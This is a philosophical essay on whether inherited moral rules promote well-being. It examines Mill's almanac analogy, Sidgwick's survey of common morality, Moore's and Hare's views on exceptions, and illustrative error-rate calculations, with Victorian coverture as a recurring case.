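# Do Commonsense Moral Rules Lead to Good Consequences? Utilitarian and Cultural-Evolutionary Arguments

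## The question and the four claims it contains

Commonsense morality is the set of moral rules that most people in a society accept and teach without deriving them from a theory. Most people learn these rules in childhood, and many never ask what the rules are for. Philosophers have long asked whether the rules promote well-being. More recently, economists, anthropologists and psychologists have investigated the same question with models, field studies and experiments.

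Two rules from Victorian England show why the question is hard to answer: people ought to keep their promises, and wives ought to obey their husbands. The law backed the husband's authority. Under coverture, the doctrine that husband and wife were one person in law, a wife's earnings, savings and jewellery became her husband's and she could not sue in her own name, according to a University of St Andrews summary of women's legal position. Parliament let wives in general keep their earnings only from 1870, and the property they brought to a marriage only from 1882. Public opinion backed the husband too, and John Stuart Mill complained in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) of having to argue against an "almost universal opinion". According to Ablow's *'One Flesh,' One Person, and the 1870 Married Women's Property Act*, many conservatives saw coverture as a positive good that guaranteed sympathy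 between spouses, while many progressives replied that only legal equality would let husband and wife enter fully into each other's feelings.

In Britain in 1850, people widely and sincerely believed that wives should be subordinate to their husbands and that promises should be kept, and both rules were old. Anyone who trusted a rule because everyone around them accepted it had the same reason to trust both. Nearly everyone in Britain still believes that keeping promises does good, but few now believe that subordinating wives did.

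In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished two meanings of "common sense" in morality. He called the code that public opinion imposes on the members of a community "Positive Morality". He reserved "the morality of Common Sense" for a body of moral truth supported by the consensus of mankind, or at least of people who are both enlightened and serious about morality. An inquiry into whether inherited rules do good has to start from the public code, including its bad rules. If it counted only the rules that enlightened people endorse, it would exclude the subordination of wives from the start, and the remaining rules would look good because the bad ones had already been removed.

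### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Utilitarianism is the view that what is right depends only on how much well-being results, counting everyone equally. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, breaks the view into four elements: consequentialism (only consequences matter in the end), welfarism (what matters in the consequences is well-being), impartiality (everyone's well-being counts the same) and aggregationism (the overall value is the sum of individuals' well-being). People who reject all four can still wonder whether honesty makes people better off, even if they think lying is wrong whatever its effects. But the answer matters more to a utilitarian, because utilitarianism offers no other reason to favor a rule that has bad effects.

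In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill called general moral rules such as "do not lie" secondary principles, and held that people need them to apply the principle of utility at all. He thought it was a mistake for a utilitarian to ignore inherited rules and work out the consequences afresh each time.

The position makes sense once we separate a criterion of right, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. A doctor who aims at her patient's health may serve it best by following a checklist that never mentions health. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who reject utilitarianism because nobody could apply it in practice have confused the two, because their objection applies only to the procedure. The idea is much older than his terms for it. In 1712 George Berkeley wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia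 of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, that although the good of mankind is the reason for the rule, "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

*The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) explains why following rules could lead to better consequences than choosing each act by its expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. To choose this way, a person must know every available act, its possible outcomes, and how good or bad and how likely each outcome is. People seldom know all this, and finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. Hooker's example is a commuter who walks to work for months, losing 45 minutes a day, while researching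 which of two cheap bicycles to buy. People also make mistakes when they hurry, and they bias their calculations in their own favour. Everyone knows that others do this. Hooker argues that if people expected others to lie or steal whenever the calculation seemed to favour it, they would spend a great deal on protecting themselves and trust very little of what anyone told them.

We can calculate how reliable a person's judgement must be for breaking a rule to do more good than harm. Suppose someone who normally tells the truth sometimes thinks a lie would be better. Let p be the chance that the lie really is better, b the good it does if so, and c the harm it does if not. Lying in such cases does good on balance only if p × b > (1 − p) × c, so p must exceed c / (b + c). If a mistaken lie does four times as much harm as a justified lie does good, the person has to be right more than 80% of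 the time. Whether people are right that often is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the person and the kind of case.

Total good is what counts in such comparisons, and the number of correct choices can be a poor guide to it. Hooker imagines one procedure that leads to 990 acts that are each the best possible and 10 that are disastrous, and another that leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. The second procedure may well do more good, though it never picks the best act.

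So a person can use the best decision procedure and still sometimes do the less good thing. In Hooker's example, a boss asks an employee whether he left work early yesterday. The employee did, nobody saw him, and the truth will annoy the boss and strain their relationship. Lying would not prevent a disaster, so he follows the rule and tells the truth. An act-consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, has to call this answer wrong even though the employee chose it by the right method. A rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally absorbed them, can call it right. They disagree about the criterion of rightness, but both need to know what consequences the rules have.

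### Four claims about a rule

People who say that commonsense morality has good consequences may mean any of these:

- The usefulness claim is that a rule does more good than having no rule on the matter.
- The best-available claim is that a rule does about as much good as any alternative the society could adopt.
- The guidance claim is that people do more good by following the rule than by judging each case themselves.
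- The improvement claim is that a society's rules tend to do more good as time passes.

Truth-telling shows that a moral rule can be useful without being the best available. A rule against all lying is very likely useful, since without some such rule nobody could rely on what anyone else said. But Mill allowed exceptions, such as keeping information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. If he was right, a rule with those exceptions would do more good. Common opinion is little help in deciding which exceptions belong in the best rule. Sidgwick observed that people who all agree that one ought to speak the truth have no clear answer about advocates' speeches in court, religious ceremonies, or false statements to enemies and robbers. Medical ethics in Britain and America has since turned against Mill's exception for the dangerously ill.

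An obviously flawed rule may also be the best available, because a society has to be able to teach it. Hooker counts against a rule the time and effort people spend teaching it and absorbing it until it shapes their motives. A long and exact code about lying might therefore do less good than a short, crude one.

The guidance claim could therefore fail while the best-available claim holds. A short rule such as "don't lie" gives the wrong answer in some cases, and a well-informed person with unusually good judgement might spot them often enough to pass the test set out above. Almost everyone else would still tell the truth, so general trust would survive that person's occasional lie. The rule would still be the best one to teach, even though this person would do more good by sometimes breaking it.

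The guidance claim can also be true of a rule that is worse than having no rule. Suppose that in some society honesty requires people to voice every unflattering opinion they have of one another, so that people take silence to mean an opinion too bad to say aloud. Everyone might have been happier if this rule had never taken hold. But now that it has, someone who keeps quiet out of kindness hurts people more than someone who speaks bluntly, so following the rule has better consequences.

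We can know whether a rule is improving and still know little about how good it is at any given time. If people come to excuse polite lies, then commercial ones, then political ones, their rule against lying may do less good in each generation but still more than having no rule would. A very bad rule may improve for centuries and still be far from the best.

One of the claims does imply another. A rule that does about as well as any alternative cannot do much worse than no rule, because having no rule is one of the alternatives. People are more often tempted to reason in the other direction and conclude that a society should leave a rule alone because it does some good. Sidgwick avoided this by asking only whether each rule has some "felicific" tendency, meaning a tendency to produce happiness.

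### Which consequences, and for whom

Good consequences here are gains in well-being. Mill and Sidgwick took well-being to be happiness, which they understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. Hooker mentions two rival accounts. On one, a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, and on the other, when it contains certain goods, such as friendship. The choice of account hardly matters for most rules, since theft and assault harm their victims on all three. It matters when a rule shapes what people want. A Victorian wife whose parents had raised her to want only to obey might have been content and had everything she desired, but someone who counts independence as a good in itself would still think her badly off.

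Researchers often measure something easier to observe than well-being, usually survival, population growth or social stability. Each of these can diverge from well-being. Sidgwick pointed out that a morality might be "perfectly preservative of a human community" and still be "imperfectly felicific", since harsh military discipline could save a city from its enemies while making everyone in it wretched. Survival is still relevant, since a community that starves has no well-being, but it is better evidence for a rule about storing grain than for one about how to address one's elders.

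Population growth is trickier, because some utilitarians do value having more people. Sidgwick held that we should maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Suppose 1,000 people have an average happiness of 10, for a total of 10,000. If the population grows to 1,500 and the average falls to 8, the total rises to 12,000, which Sidgwick would count as a gain. If the population instead grows to 2,000 and the average falls to 4, the total falls to 8,000, which he would count as a loss. Someone who cares only about the average would count both changes as losses. On either view, we can't tell whether population growth is good without knowing how well the people live.

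Coverture was extremely stable. A rule can last for centuries because anyone who breaks it alone suffers for it, whether or not the rule benefits people overall. Stability brings security, which people value, but it preserves bad rules along with good ones.

The answer also depends on whose well-being counts. Sidgwick followed Mill and the earlier utilitarian Jeremy Bentham in counting every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including animals. He also held that the happiness of future generations counts as much as that of the present one, after allowing for our greater uncertainty about how our acts will affect them. Most inherited rules are concerned with a much smaller group. For example, merchants who fix prices together may be honest with one another, which helps their cartel work at the buyers' expense. A study that measured only the merchants' well-being would show the benefits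 of their honesty but miss the harm to buyers.

Rules that favour insiders can still pass the wider test. Hooker defends a rule that parents take special responsibility for their own children because every child needs someone to do so, and he grants that it will often direct time and money to children when other people need them more. Judging whether such a rule does good overall means also looking at the people who went without that time and money. How the gains are spread may matter too. Sidgwick used equality only to choose between outcomes with no detectable difference in total happiness. Others give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which would strengthen the case against coverture.

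### What the different kinds of evidence can reach

No single kind of evidence is enough for all of these comparisons. Mill argued that moral rules store human experience. If he is right, his argument most directly supports the guidance claim, because a rule can draw on many lifetimes of experience while a person deciding alone has only one. Sidgwick went through the rules of common morality and looked for the good in each, which is the natural way to test usefulness. But both men relied on reflection, and reflective people can easily miss the harm in rules they grew up with.

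This is why theorists are interested in processes that might produce good rules without anyone designing them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described one, and game theorists, who study choices that depend on what other people choose, have since built formal models of how rules arise and persist. A model can show that a rule could arise and last under certain assumptions, but not that actual rules arose that way. The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed that competition between groups weeds out bad rules. This would support the improvement claim if the groups that win are also the ones whose members live well, so the difference between a group's survival and its members' well-being matters most for his proposal.

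Field researchers can count the benefits and injuries that real customs cause, but they rarely get to see the same society without the custom. Laboratory experimenters can make this comparison by giving only some groups a rule or a power to punish, but the groups are artificial, the stakes are small and the time is short.

Arguments from evolutionary origin concern the intuitions behind the rules. If natural selection shaped those intuitions for reproduction, feeling that a rule is right may be no reason to think it does good. Machines that learn norms from people raise a similar worry, because they pick up bad rules from the human record as readily as good ones. How far anyone should trust the norms they learn therefore depends on how good the human rules were.

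## Mill's argument that moral rules store human experience

Nineteenth-century opponents of utilitarianism objected that people don't have time, before acting, to work out how each possible act would affect the general happiness. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that there had been plenty of time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species", during which people had learned what various kinds of act lead to. A man tempted to rob or kill someone does not have to work out whether theft and murder make people unhappy, because earlier generations found out and taught their children. Mill compared the objection to saying that nobody can live by Christianity because there isn't time to read both Testaments before doing anything.

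Mill's best-known comparison is with navigation. The *Nautical Almanac*, which the British authorities had issued for every year since 1767, listed the predicted positions of the sun, the moon and certain stars, which sailors used to work out their own position. Sailors could not have computed these tables on deck, so they took the finished calculations to sea. Nobody doubted that navigation still depended on astronomy. Mill thought people go through life in the same way, with their minds already made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

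Mill did not think inherited moral rules were accurate. He thought that most people should live by them, and that philosophers should do so only until they found better ones, which he believed they could easily do already on many subjects. He therefore rejected the claim that the inherited rules are the best available, at least for many of them. He also denied that the received code was "of divine right". He thought moral rules, like the rules of any practical art, could improve indefinitely, and that they were always improving where the human mind was in "a progressive state", though he did not say that every society met this condition.

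Mill's discussion of lying shows how he wanted people to use moral rules. He argued that a lie told to escape an awkward moment, however expedient it may look, does two kinds of damage that the liar overlooks. It weakens the liar's own feeling for truthfulness, and it makes people less able to rely on one another's word, which Mill considered the main support of social well-being. A lie that nobody ever discovers cannot make anyone else less trusting, so his case against well-hidden lies has to rest on what they do to the liar. He also thought that people should refrain from some acts that would do good in a particular case, because acts of that kind would do harm if people generally practised them.

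He did allow exceptions, such as lying to a criminal, but only when the lie saves someone, preferably someone other than the liar, from great and undeserved harm and denial is the only way to keep the fact hidden. People should also acknowledge the exception and, if possible, define its limits, so that they do not extend it to other cases.

Mill thought people needed to appeal to the general happiness only when two moral rules conflict. For example, a man on his way to meet a friend, as he has promised, may come across an injured stranger. One rule requires him to keep the appointment and another requires him to stop and help, so he has to ask which would do more good. Such conflicts may be more common than Mill supposed. Most societies also teach people to be kind, and if kindness counts as a rule, then every well-meant lie involves a conflict between rules, and the liar may calculate whether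 lying would do more good. Mill's argument works best if the rules are fairly specific, like the rule about stopping for the injured.

### Which rules resemble an almanac

A sailor has good reasons to trust the almanac. Its compilers know exactly what they are trying to predict, anyone with the right instrument and a clear sky can check a prediction the same night, and somebody is accountable for mistakes. In 1830, after years of complaints, the Admiralty asked astronomers how to improve the almanac, and its compilers overhauled the edition for 1834.

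Some moral rules come close to this. In a market town where traders sell to one another on credit, nobody would supply a trader for long if he did not pay his debts. Most of the traders would be creditors one month and debtors the next, so they would learn how a broken promise affects both sides. If the town's customs about debt worked badly, the people who suffered from them would also be the people who could change them. Rules against theft and assault among neighbours are similar, which helps explain why Mill used theft and murder as his examples.

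Experience gives much less support to other rules. The effects of rules about how strictly to raise children, or whom people may marry, emerge over decades and mix with the effects of everything else. Parents who beat a child can see that he obeys, but not how he would have turned out if they hadn't beaten him.

People have also not always been trying to predict the same thing. Mill wrote that mankind must have acquired beliefs about how some actions affect "their happiness", but people learn mostly from what happens to themselves. Over generations, slave-owning planters learned from experience how to make slavery profitable. The slaves had experience of it too, but they had no say in the law. A rule can also go uncorrected because it silences the people it harms. Under coverture, a wife could not sue in her own name, so she could not by herself show a court what the law was doing to her.

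A deeper difference is that the stars follow the same course whatever sailors believe, while a moral rule partly creates the conditions that make it useful to follow. The philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) observed in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that where certain kinds of theft are the common rule, it is very doubtful whether one person does any good by abstaining from them. He also argued that if people will punish an act, the harm of the punishment is a reason not to do it, even if the act would otherwise have done a little good. So a community may correctly learn from long experience that people who defy a custom suffer for it, even when they suffer only because everyone else enforces the custom.

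### When custom is evidence

In *The Subjection of Women*, published six years after *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued against the rule of men over women, a very old and almost universal custom. If moral rules store experience, such a custom should store a great deal of it. Mill accepted that when a practice is widespread, this is sometimes a strong reason to think that it does good, or at least once did. He said that this holds when people adopted the practice, or kept it up, as a means to good ends, and relied on experience of what achieves those ends.

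For the rule of men over women to rest on experience, Mill argued, societies would have had to try rule by women, equality, and various mixed arrangements, and then choose rule by men because experience showed that it made both sexes happiest. Even then, their choice would only have been evidence that the arrangement was best when they adopted it, since the reasons for it might since have disappeared.

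Mill argued that the case for male rule rested on theory alone, because no society had tried any other arrangement. Its defenders nevertheless believed they had experience on their side. Nor had anyone chosen male rule after deliberation. In Mill's account, women were physically weaker and men wanted them, so from the earliest times every woman was in bondage to some man. The law then turned this physical fact into a legal right.

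Mill expected readers to object that male rule could hardly have lasted into a civilised age unless it suited human nature and did some good. He replied that people in power come to identify both their good and bad feelings with keeping it, and that institutions founded on force give way slowly, one at a time, starting with those least connected with daily life. He compared male rule to slavery, noting that less than forty years earlier Englishmen could still legally own human beings, although only a tiny part of the population profited from it and most others abhorred it. If slavery could last despite this, the survival of a custom that benefited half the population was weak evidence that it did good.

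Mill conceded that custom and general feeling would be decisive against him unless he could show that "my judge has been tampered with", meaning that the feeling came from something other than the soundness of the custom. Modern debunking arguments take the same form, using the causes of a belief as grounds for doubting it. Mill had already made a more general version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that wherever one class is dominant, much of the country's morality comes from that class's interests and its sense of superiority. His examples included Spartans and helots, planters and slaves, and men and women.

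The rule about promises partly passes this test. No assembly ever compared a society with promises to one without them, but people break promises all the time and their neighbours see what follows, so every breach is a small trial of the alternative. A wife's disobedience in 1850 was not a trial of equality in the same way. The law, the available jobs and her neighbours' opinions all favoured wives who obeyed, so what happened to her showed how one woman fared under those conditions. Broken promises show what happens when a few people break promises that most people keep, which is good evidence that the rule is useful, but they reveal little about how things would go if everyone adopted a different rule, such as one that released people from promises made under pressure.

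The test may be too strict, because it requires people to have known what they were trying to achieve. A practice could do good even if nobody had ever compared it with an alternative, for instance if groups without it tended to collapse. Mill did not consider this possibility.

The absence of a trial also weakened Mill's own case, because if no society had ever tried equality, experience could not show that it would work. Mill responded by placing the burden of proof on his opponents. He held that there is a presumption in favour of freedom and impartiality, so anyone who wants to restrict people or treat them unequally has to show that the general good requires it. A reader who did not share that presumption would have had very little evidence to judge by in 1869. Parliament began a trial the following year, when it let wives keep their earnings, and the change did not destroy marriage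 in Britain.

### Bradley's objection

Even if a rule rests on the kind of experience Mill's test requires, it is not obvious why someone should follow it against his own judgement. F. H. Bradley argued in *Ethical Studies* (1876) that a utilitarian could give no satisfactory reason. For the utilitarian, the rules in what Bradley called the "moral Almanack" are only means to the greatest surplus of pleasure, and whether a means works is a matter of opinion. To make the rules binding, the utilitarian would have to assume either that mankind's general opinion about the means is infallible, or that a person must follow a rule even when he thinks it is mistaken. Bradley saw no ground for either assumption.

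Bradley imagined a man who has thought as carefully as he can, is not trying to please himself, and is certain that in his case adultery would add to the happiness of the world. If happiness is what matters, Bradley asked, is it not immoral for this man to keep the rule against adultery? He also quoted the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, who said that it may be a good rule not to look for more than 5 per cent on investments, but only a fool would refuse 10 per cent if it came with perfect safety. Bradley concluded that the theory makes moral rules our servants rather than our masters. He thought this would encourage people to argue constantly about exceptions, which he called "the death of morality".

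Bradley later softened this. In bracketed notes in the second edition, he conceded that any moral view must leave room for private judgement, and that no moral law is absolute, because duties conflict. He also gave what he thought was the utilitarian's only possible reply, that a person's settled moral judgement may, through past habit, already contain the best estimate of what produces pleasure. Bradley allowed that this might be true in general, but argued that a utilitarian could not treat custom as the final authority, and Mill would have agreed.

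The weak point in the argument is the man's certainty, which is a good reason to act only if people who feel that certain about adultery are usually right. Bradley wrote that telling him he must be mistaken "does not touch the question", but it does if the question is what he should do. The same applies to the investor, since in real life someone who hears of a perfectly safe investment paying twice the normal return has good reason to suspect a fraud.

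### Moore on useful rules and exceptions

Moore agreed with Mill that acts are right because of their results, though he denied that pleasure is the only good. He took moral laws to be predictions, like an engineer's forecast that a bridge will bear a certain load, but much less reliable. Nobody can trace the effects of an act through all future time, so people have to assume that its effects fade and that a gain over the next few months or years will not be reversed later. Nobody can consider every possible act either. Moore thought that ethics could at most show which of a few familiar alternatives generally does more good in the near future, which limits what people could have learned from the long human past that Mill relied on.

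Moore still defended some common rules. He argued that as long as most people want to go on living, murder does harm beyond the death itself, because if it were common, fear of it would take up time people could put to better use. He thought similar arguments supported industry, temperance, keeping promises and respecting property. These rules help to keep civilised society going, which is necessary on almost any view of what is good in itself. So people who disagree about whether well-being is pleasure, satisfied desire or something else can accept the argument.

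Moore did not think that this argument covered everything in the common code. Defenders of the rules of chastity usually appealed to conjugal jealousy and fathers' affection for their children, but Moore could imagine a civilised society without these feelings, where that defence would fail.

Moore's argument about property is also too general to favor one property rule over another. People work better when they can count on keeping things, which is a reason to have some rule about property. Coverture, the old marriage law, was such a rule, so the argument supports the usefulness of both coverture and the law that replaced it.

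Moore came close to contradicting Mill on the question of better rules. He doubted that ethics could show a rule to be useful unless people already generally practised it. He complained that reformers propose rules that most people could not follow by trying, rules that would do good only if human nature were different, or rules whose usefulness depends on conditions that may soon change. He added that this limit hardly matters in practice, since one person probably cannot get everyone to adopt a new rule. That may be a fair answer to a private individual deciding how to behave, but it would have been a poor answer to a member of Parliament voting on married women's property.

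Moore was stricter than Mill about exceptions. He accepted that breaking a useful rule would sometimes have the best results, but he argued that nobody can know when, and that people therefore ought never to break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised. If keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, it is probably best in this one. Against that, the person has only his own estimate of the effects, which is uncertain and usually biased, because the question seldom comes up unless he strongly wants something he could get by breaking the rule. Mill had answered the worry about bias by pointing out that every moral doctrine leaves room for self-deception. That was a fair defence of utilitarianism against its rivals, but the guidance claim depends on how often people are wrong when they make exceptions, and Moore addressed that question.

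Moore added that breaking a rule sets an example. Even if someone correctly sees that his case is special, other people will notice the breach and miss the special circumstances, so a justified exception will tend to encourage unjustified ones. He will also find his own next breach easier to approve of. The effect on others disappears if nobody finds out, and Sidgwick took seriously the awkward idea that an exception might be right only if it stays secret.

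Moore was this strict about only a small class of rules. If a rule is bad but everyone practises it, he thought that conforming was still very probably right, but he allowed that a person might rightly judge otherwise, since their example would help to break down a bad custom. Where nobody can show that a rule is generally useful, which he thought was true of most rules moralists recommend, he told people to judge their act directly by how good or bad its effects would be.

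### Counting the errors

Moore's argument has a gap, because a rule that is right in most cases may still be wrong in the cases where a careful person thinks it is. To find out, we need to know how common true exceptions are and how well that person can tell them apart from ordinary cases.

If a rule applies on 100 occasions and breaking it would be best on 5 of them, someone who always obeys makes 5 errors. Someone who judges each case for herself, and is fairly good at it, might spot 80% of the true exceptions and wrongly see an exception in only 10% of the ordinary cases. On average, she would miss 1 of the 5 exceptions and wrongly break the rule in 9.5 of the 95 ordinary cases. That makes 10.5 errors, more than twice as many as someone who always obeys.

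She goes wrong because ordinary cases are much more common than exceptions. Of the 13.5 times she believes she has found an exception, she is right 4 times, or about 30%, and she may feel just as sure the other 9.5 times.

If 30 of the 100 cases are true exceptions, the result reverses. Always obeying the rule produces 30 errors. The woman makes 13, because she misses 6 exceptions and wrongly breaks the rule in 7 of the 70 ordinary cases. At these error rates, the two approaches produce equally many errors when about 11 of the 100 cases are exceptions.

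| True exceptions in 100 cases | Errors from always obeying | Exceptions missed by judging | Wrongful breaches by judging | Total errors from judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 11 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

Moore's premise was that the rule is best in a large majority of cases. His advice is good if the rule is best in 95 cases in 100 but bad if it is best in only 70, which is arguably still a large majority.

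The comparison so far treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If a wrongful breach does four times as much harm as a missed exception, obeying the rule is better even with 30 exceptions, because it does 30 units of harm and judging each case does 34. If a missed exception does ten times as much harm as a wrongful breach, judging is better even with only 5 exceptions, because it does 19.5 units of harm and obeying does 50. Mill's conditions for lying fit the second case, because he allowed lying only where the truth would lead to great and undeserved harm.

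As Moore points out, breaking a rule may also lead other people to break it wrongly. In the case with 30 exceptions and equally harmful errors, the woman breaks the rule 31 times and makes 17 fewer errors than the person who always obeys. Her advantage disappears if every two of her breaches lead other people to commit slightly more than one wrongful breach.

Besides obeying a rule or judging each case, people can amend the rule. Suppose that 25 of the 30 exceptions are of a single kind that everybody can recognise, such as lies to a would-be murderer. If society writes that exception into the rule, someone who always obeys the amended rule makes only 5 errors, while the woman who judges the remaining 75 cases for herself would make 8. This is a strong argument for Mill's advice to acknowledge exceptions openly and define their limits. It also means that the guidance claim can be true of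 a refined rule even if it is false of the crude one.

The percentages are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones, because they would have to know which breaches really were for the best.

### Rule worship and Hare's two levels

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that it is superstitious rule worship to obey a rule when you know that breaking it would have better results. He was criticising people who make rules the criterion of right. He accepted that utilitarians could use rules of thumb when they have no time to calculate or suspect themselves of bias. So his criticism doesn't apply to the woman in the example if she obeys the rule because she has counted her past mistakes.

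This objection is harder for Moore to answer, because he said we should "never" break such rules. Someone who has promised to be home by six and sees a child drowning at ten to six knows that he should break the promise. Moore could say that rescuing the child is also a rule, but then he would need a way to settle conflicts between rules, and Mill's was to ask which act does more good.

In *Moral Conflicts* (1978) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tried to keep what was right on both sides by dividing moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles that they mostly learned as children. At the critical level, they examine the consequences to settle conflicts between the principles and to decide which principles people should have. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical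 level. Humans are not like that, so Hare advised them to stay at the intuitive level most of the time, especially under pressure.

Critical thinking is more likely to succeed when a person has time and wants nothing in particular. In the example above, if calm reflection cut the woman's wrongful exceptions from 10% of ordinary cases to 2%, she would make 2.9 errors when there are 5 true exceptions, fewer than the person who always obeys.

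Deciding when to move from intuitive to critical thinking is difficult because nobody makes that decision from a third, impartial level. A man who wants to commit adultery decides for himself whether his case calls for critical thinking, and his desire may bias the decision. Hare relied on upbringing to guard against this. People who have properly absorbed a principle feel reluctant to break it and uneasy afterwards, even if breaking it was justified, and this reluctance restrains them when their reasoning is bad. This demands a lot of parents, because teaching a principle firmly enough to withstand temptation may stop the child from ever learning to question it, while encouraging questions may leave the principle too weak to resist temptation. Hare thought that people could acquire the habit first and learn to criticise it later.

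Good habits of this kind also depend on good principles. A Victorian husband who stayed at the intuitive level would have expected his wife to obey him, and he might have felt uneasy about giving up the authority he was raised to exercise. Only critical thinking could have corrected him. To do it well, he would have needed to know how marriages go when the law treats husband and wife as equals, and in 1850 no country offered an example.

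## Sidgwick's survey of the rules of common morality

A century before Hare, Sidgwick applied the kind of critical thinking that Hare recommended to nearly the whole moral code of Victorian England. In Book III of *The Methods of Ethics* he tried to state exactly the common rules about kindness, justice, promises, truth-telling and much else. In Book IV he asked how those rules affect happiness. He concluded that common morality is "at least unconsciously Utilitarian", meaning that people generally approve of conduct that makes people happy, though seldom for that reason.

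Sidgwick compared common morality to a craft in which workers rely on trained instinct and rules of thumb until science explains why their methods work. A builder may know how thick a beam should be long before anyone can calculate the load it will bear. Utilitarianism would then explain the moral rules that work and correct the others, as engineering does for the builder's instinct.

### Hume's virtues and Smith's reply

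Sidgwick started from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argued that every quality people count as a virtue is useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. For example, kindness and justice are useful to others, thrift is useful to the thrifty person, wit is agreeable to others, and cheerfulness is agreeable to the cheerful person. Sidgwick thought that any reader of the book would have to accept at least that all the commonly recognised virtues produce pleasure, directly or indirectly.

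Hume made an exception for what he called the "monkish virtues", among them celibacy, fasting, penance, silence and solitude. He thought they did nobody any good and counted them as vices, which shows that a quality could fail his test. But many Christians had sincerely admired these qualities for more than a thousand years, so his generalisation held only for people whom religion had not, in his opinion, misled.

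In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith agreed with his friend Hume that the qualities we approve of are the useful ones, but he denied that we approve of them mainly because they are useful. He thought it absurd to suppose that we praise a man for the same reason we praise a well-made chest of drawers. In his view, we approve of an action mainly when we can share the feelings that prompted it, and Nature has arranged matters so that these feelings mostly serve society.

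Sidgwick did not need to settle this dispute, because Hume and Smith agreed that virtue and usefulness coincide. But if Hume was right that people approve of conduct because they notice that it does good, we can expect them to approve of useful conduct in cases that no philosopher has checked. If Smith was right, that expectation depends on Nature having arranged for approval and usefulness to coincide, and a reader who doubts this has to check each rule separately.

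### The cumulative argument

A critic could accept all this and say that the agreement is vague, and that it would break down if anyone measured how much happiness each rule produces. Sidgwick answered by pointing to details. He thought that several kinds of agreement, none of them conclusive alone, added up to a strong case. He claimed that considerations of happiness do the following:

- They support the current rules. People who can rely on promises can make plans.
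- They support the limits that people already set to the rules. Few people think that a promise extracted by force is binding, and if such promises were binding, force would pay better.
- They explain anomalies. After a railway accident, people call for severe punishment of a lapse that they would otherwise have thought trivial, which makes little sense if punishment should match the wickedness of the intention but some sense if it should prevent accidents.
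- They explain why some duties are weightier than others. Breaking a definite agreement is worse than disappointing a vague hope, because the person was counting on it more.
- They settle conflicts and disputes. When two rules clash, or people disagree about what a rule requires, each side usually argues that its answer would have better effects.
- They explain much of the difference between the moral codes of different ages and countries.

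For the last of these, Sidgwick used examples from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, whom he considered an opponent of utilitarianism. According to Stewart, South Sea Islanders thought theft a minor offence because they could live with little work. Societies with little commerce condemned lending at interest because lenders there usually profited from a neighbour's desperation. Where the law did a poor job of punishing crime, people tolerated private killing.

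Some of these arguments are much better than others. The agreement about limits is weaker evidence than it seems. If people had adopted the rule about promises for reasons unconnected with happiness, it would be odd for the accepted exceptions to fall just where keeping the promise stops doing good. But someone who thinks of a promise as a bond that a person freely takes on would also make an exception for promises made under force, without thinking about happiness. The argument from disputes shows that people accept effects on happiness as a reason, but not that they are right about the effects, especially as both sides claim that their own answer promotes happiness.

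The comparison of codes is the argument that could most easily have turned out false. Travellers might have found, for example, that people excused theft most readily where goods took the most labour to produce. Still, a few examples chosen to illustrate a pattern cannot show how often it holds. Sidgwick also made the pattern very hard to refute. He said that codes differ partly because actions have different effects in different societies, and partly because people differ in how well they foresee those effects or how much they care about them. A code full of harmful rules fits this explanation as well as a good one does, because we can always say that its followers were ignorant or indifferent.

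### Five rules and their effects

Utilitarians count everyone equally, but common morality tells people to put their families and friends first, so this rule was the hardest case for Sidgwick's claim. Sidgwick gave three arguments for it. Affection is the source of our most intense pleasures, and helping the people we love keeps affection alive. Relatives and friends also come to expect help and are hurt when none arrives. There are usually good reasons for help to come from family and friends, since children cannot look after themselves, we know best what those close to us need, and most of us can do much good to only a few people. Sidgwick doubted that people who stopped loving their families would love mankind instead. He thought most would feel only what Aristotle called a "watery kindness" for everyone.

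These are strong reasons to have some duty to one's family, but they help much less in deciding how far it should go, for example whether a rich man may leave his whole fortune to his children. Sidgwick admitted that much about family duties was in dispute. He took the way people argued about them as his best evidence, because each side forecast how its preferred rule would affect human happiness.

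Gratitude is useful because people often need help they cannot buy, such as advice in a private trouble. Since most people are fairly selfish, few would go on giving costly help if nobody ever repaid it. Sidgwick noticed that a kindness loses its charm if the giver wants a return, yet we would find it hard to stay friends with someone who was never grateful. He explained this by saying that people usually act from several motives at once. A woman may help a friend out of pure goodwill and still find it easier to keep helping because she trusts, vaguely, that he would do the same for her.

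Sidgwick thought that people's idea of justice combined several distinct things. One is the habit of obeying the law, which he considered so valuable that people should usually obey even a harmful law. Another is rewarding people who deserve it, which encourages useful conduct. When desert is not relevant, people fall back on equal shares, which he thought also promotes happiness, because people hate being treated as inferior, especially when there is no reason for it.

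These parts of justice can conflict. Conservatives appeal to the expectations people have formed under the existing order, and reformers appeal to a fairer distribution. Sidgwick thought that nobody could settle such a dispute by examining the idea of justice, because the idea itself contains the conflict. The utilitarian has to weigh the disappointments against the gains. In the case of married women's property, the disappointment would be that of husbands who had expected to control their wives' money, and the gains would be those of the wives.

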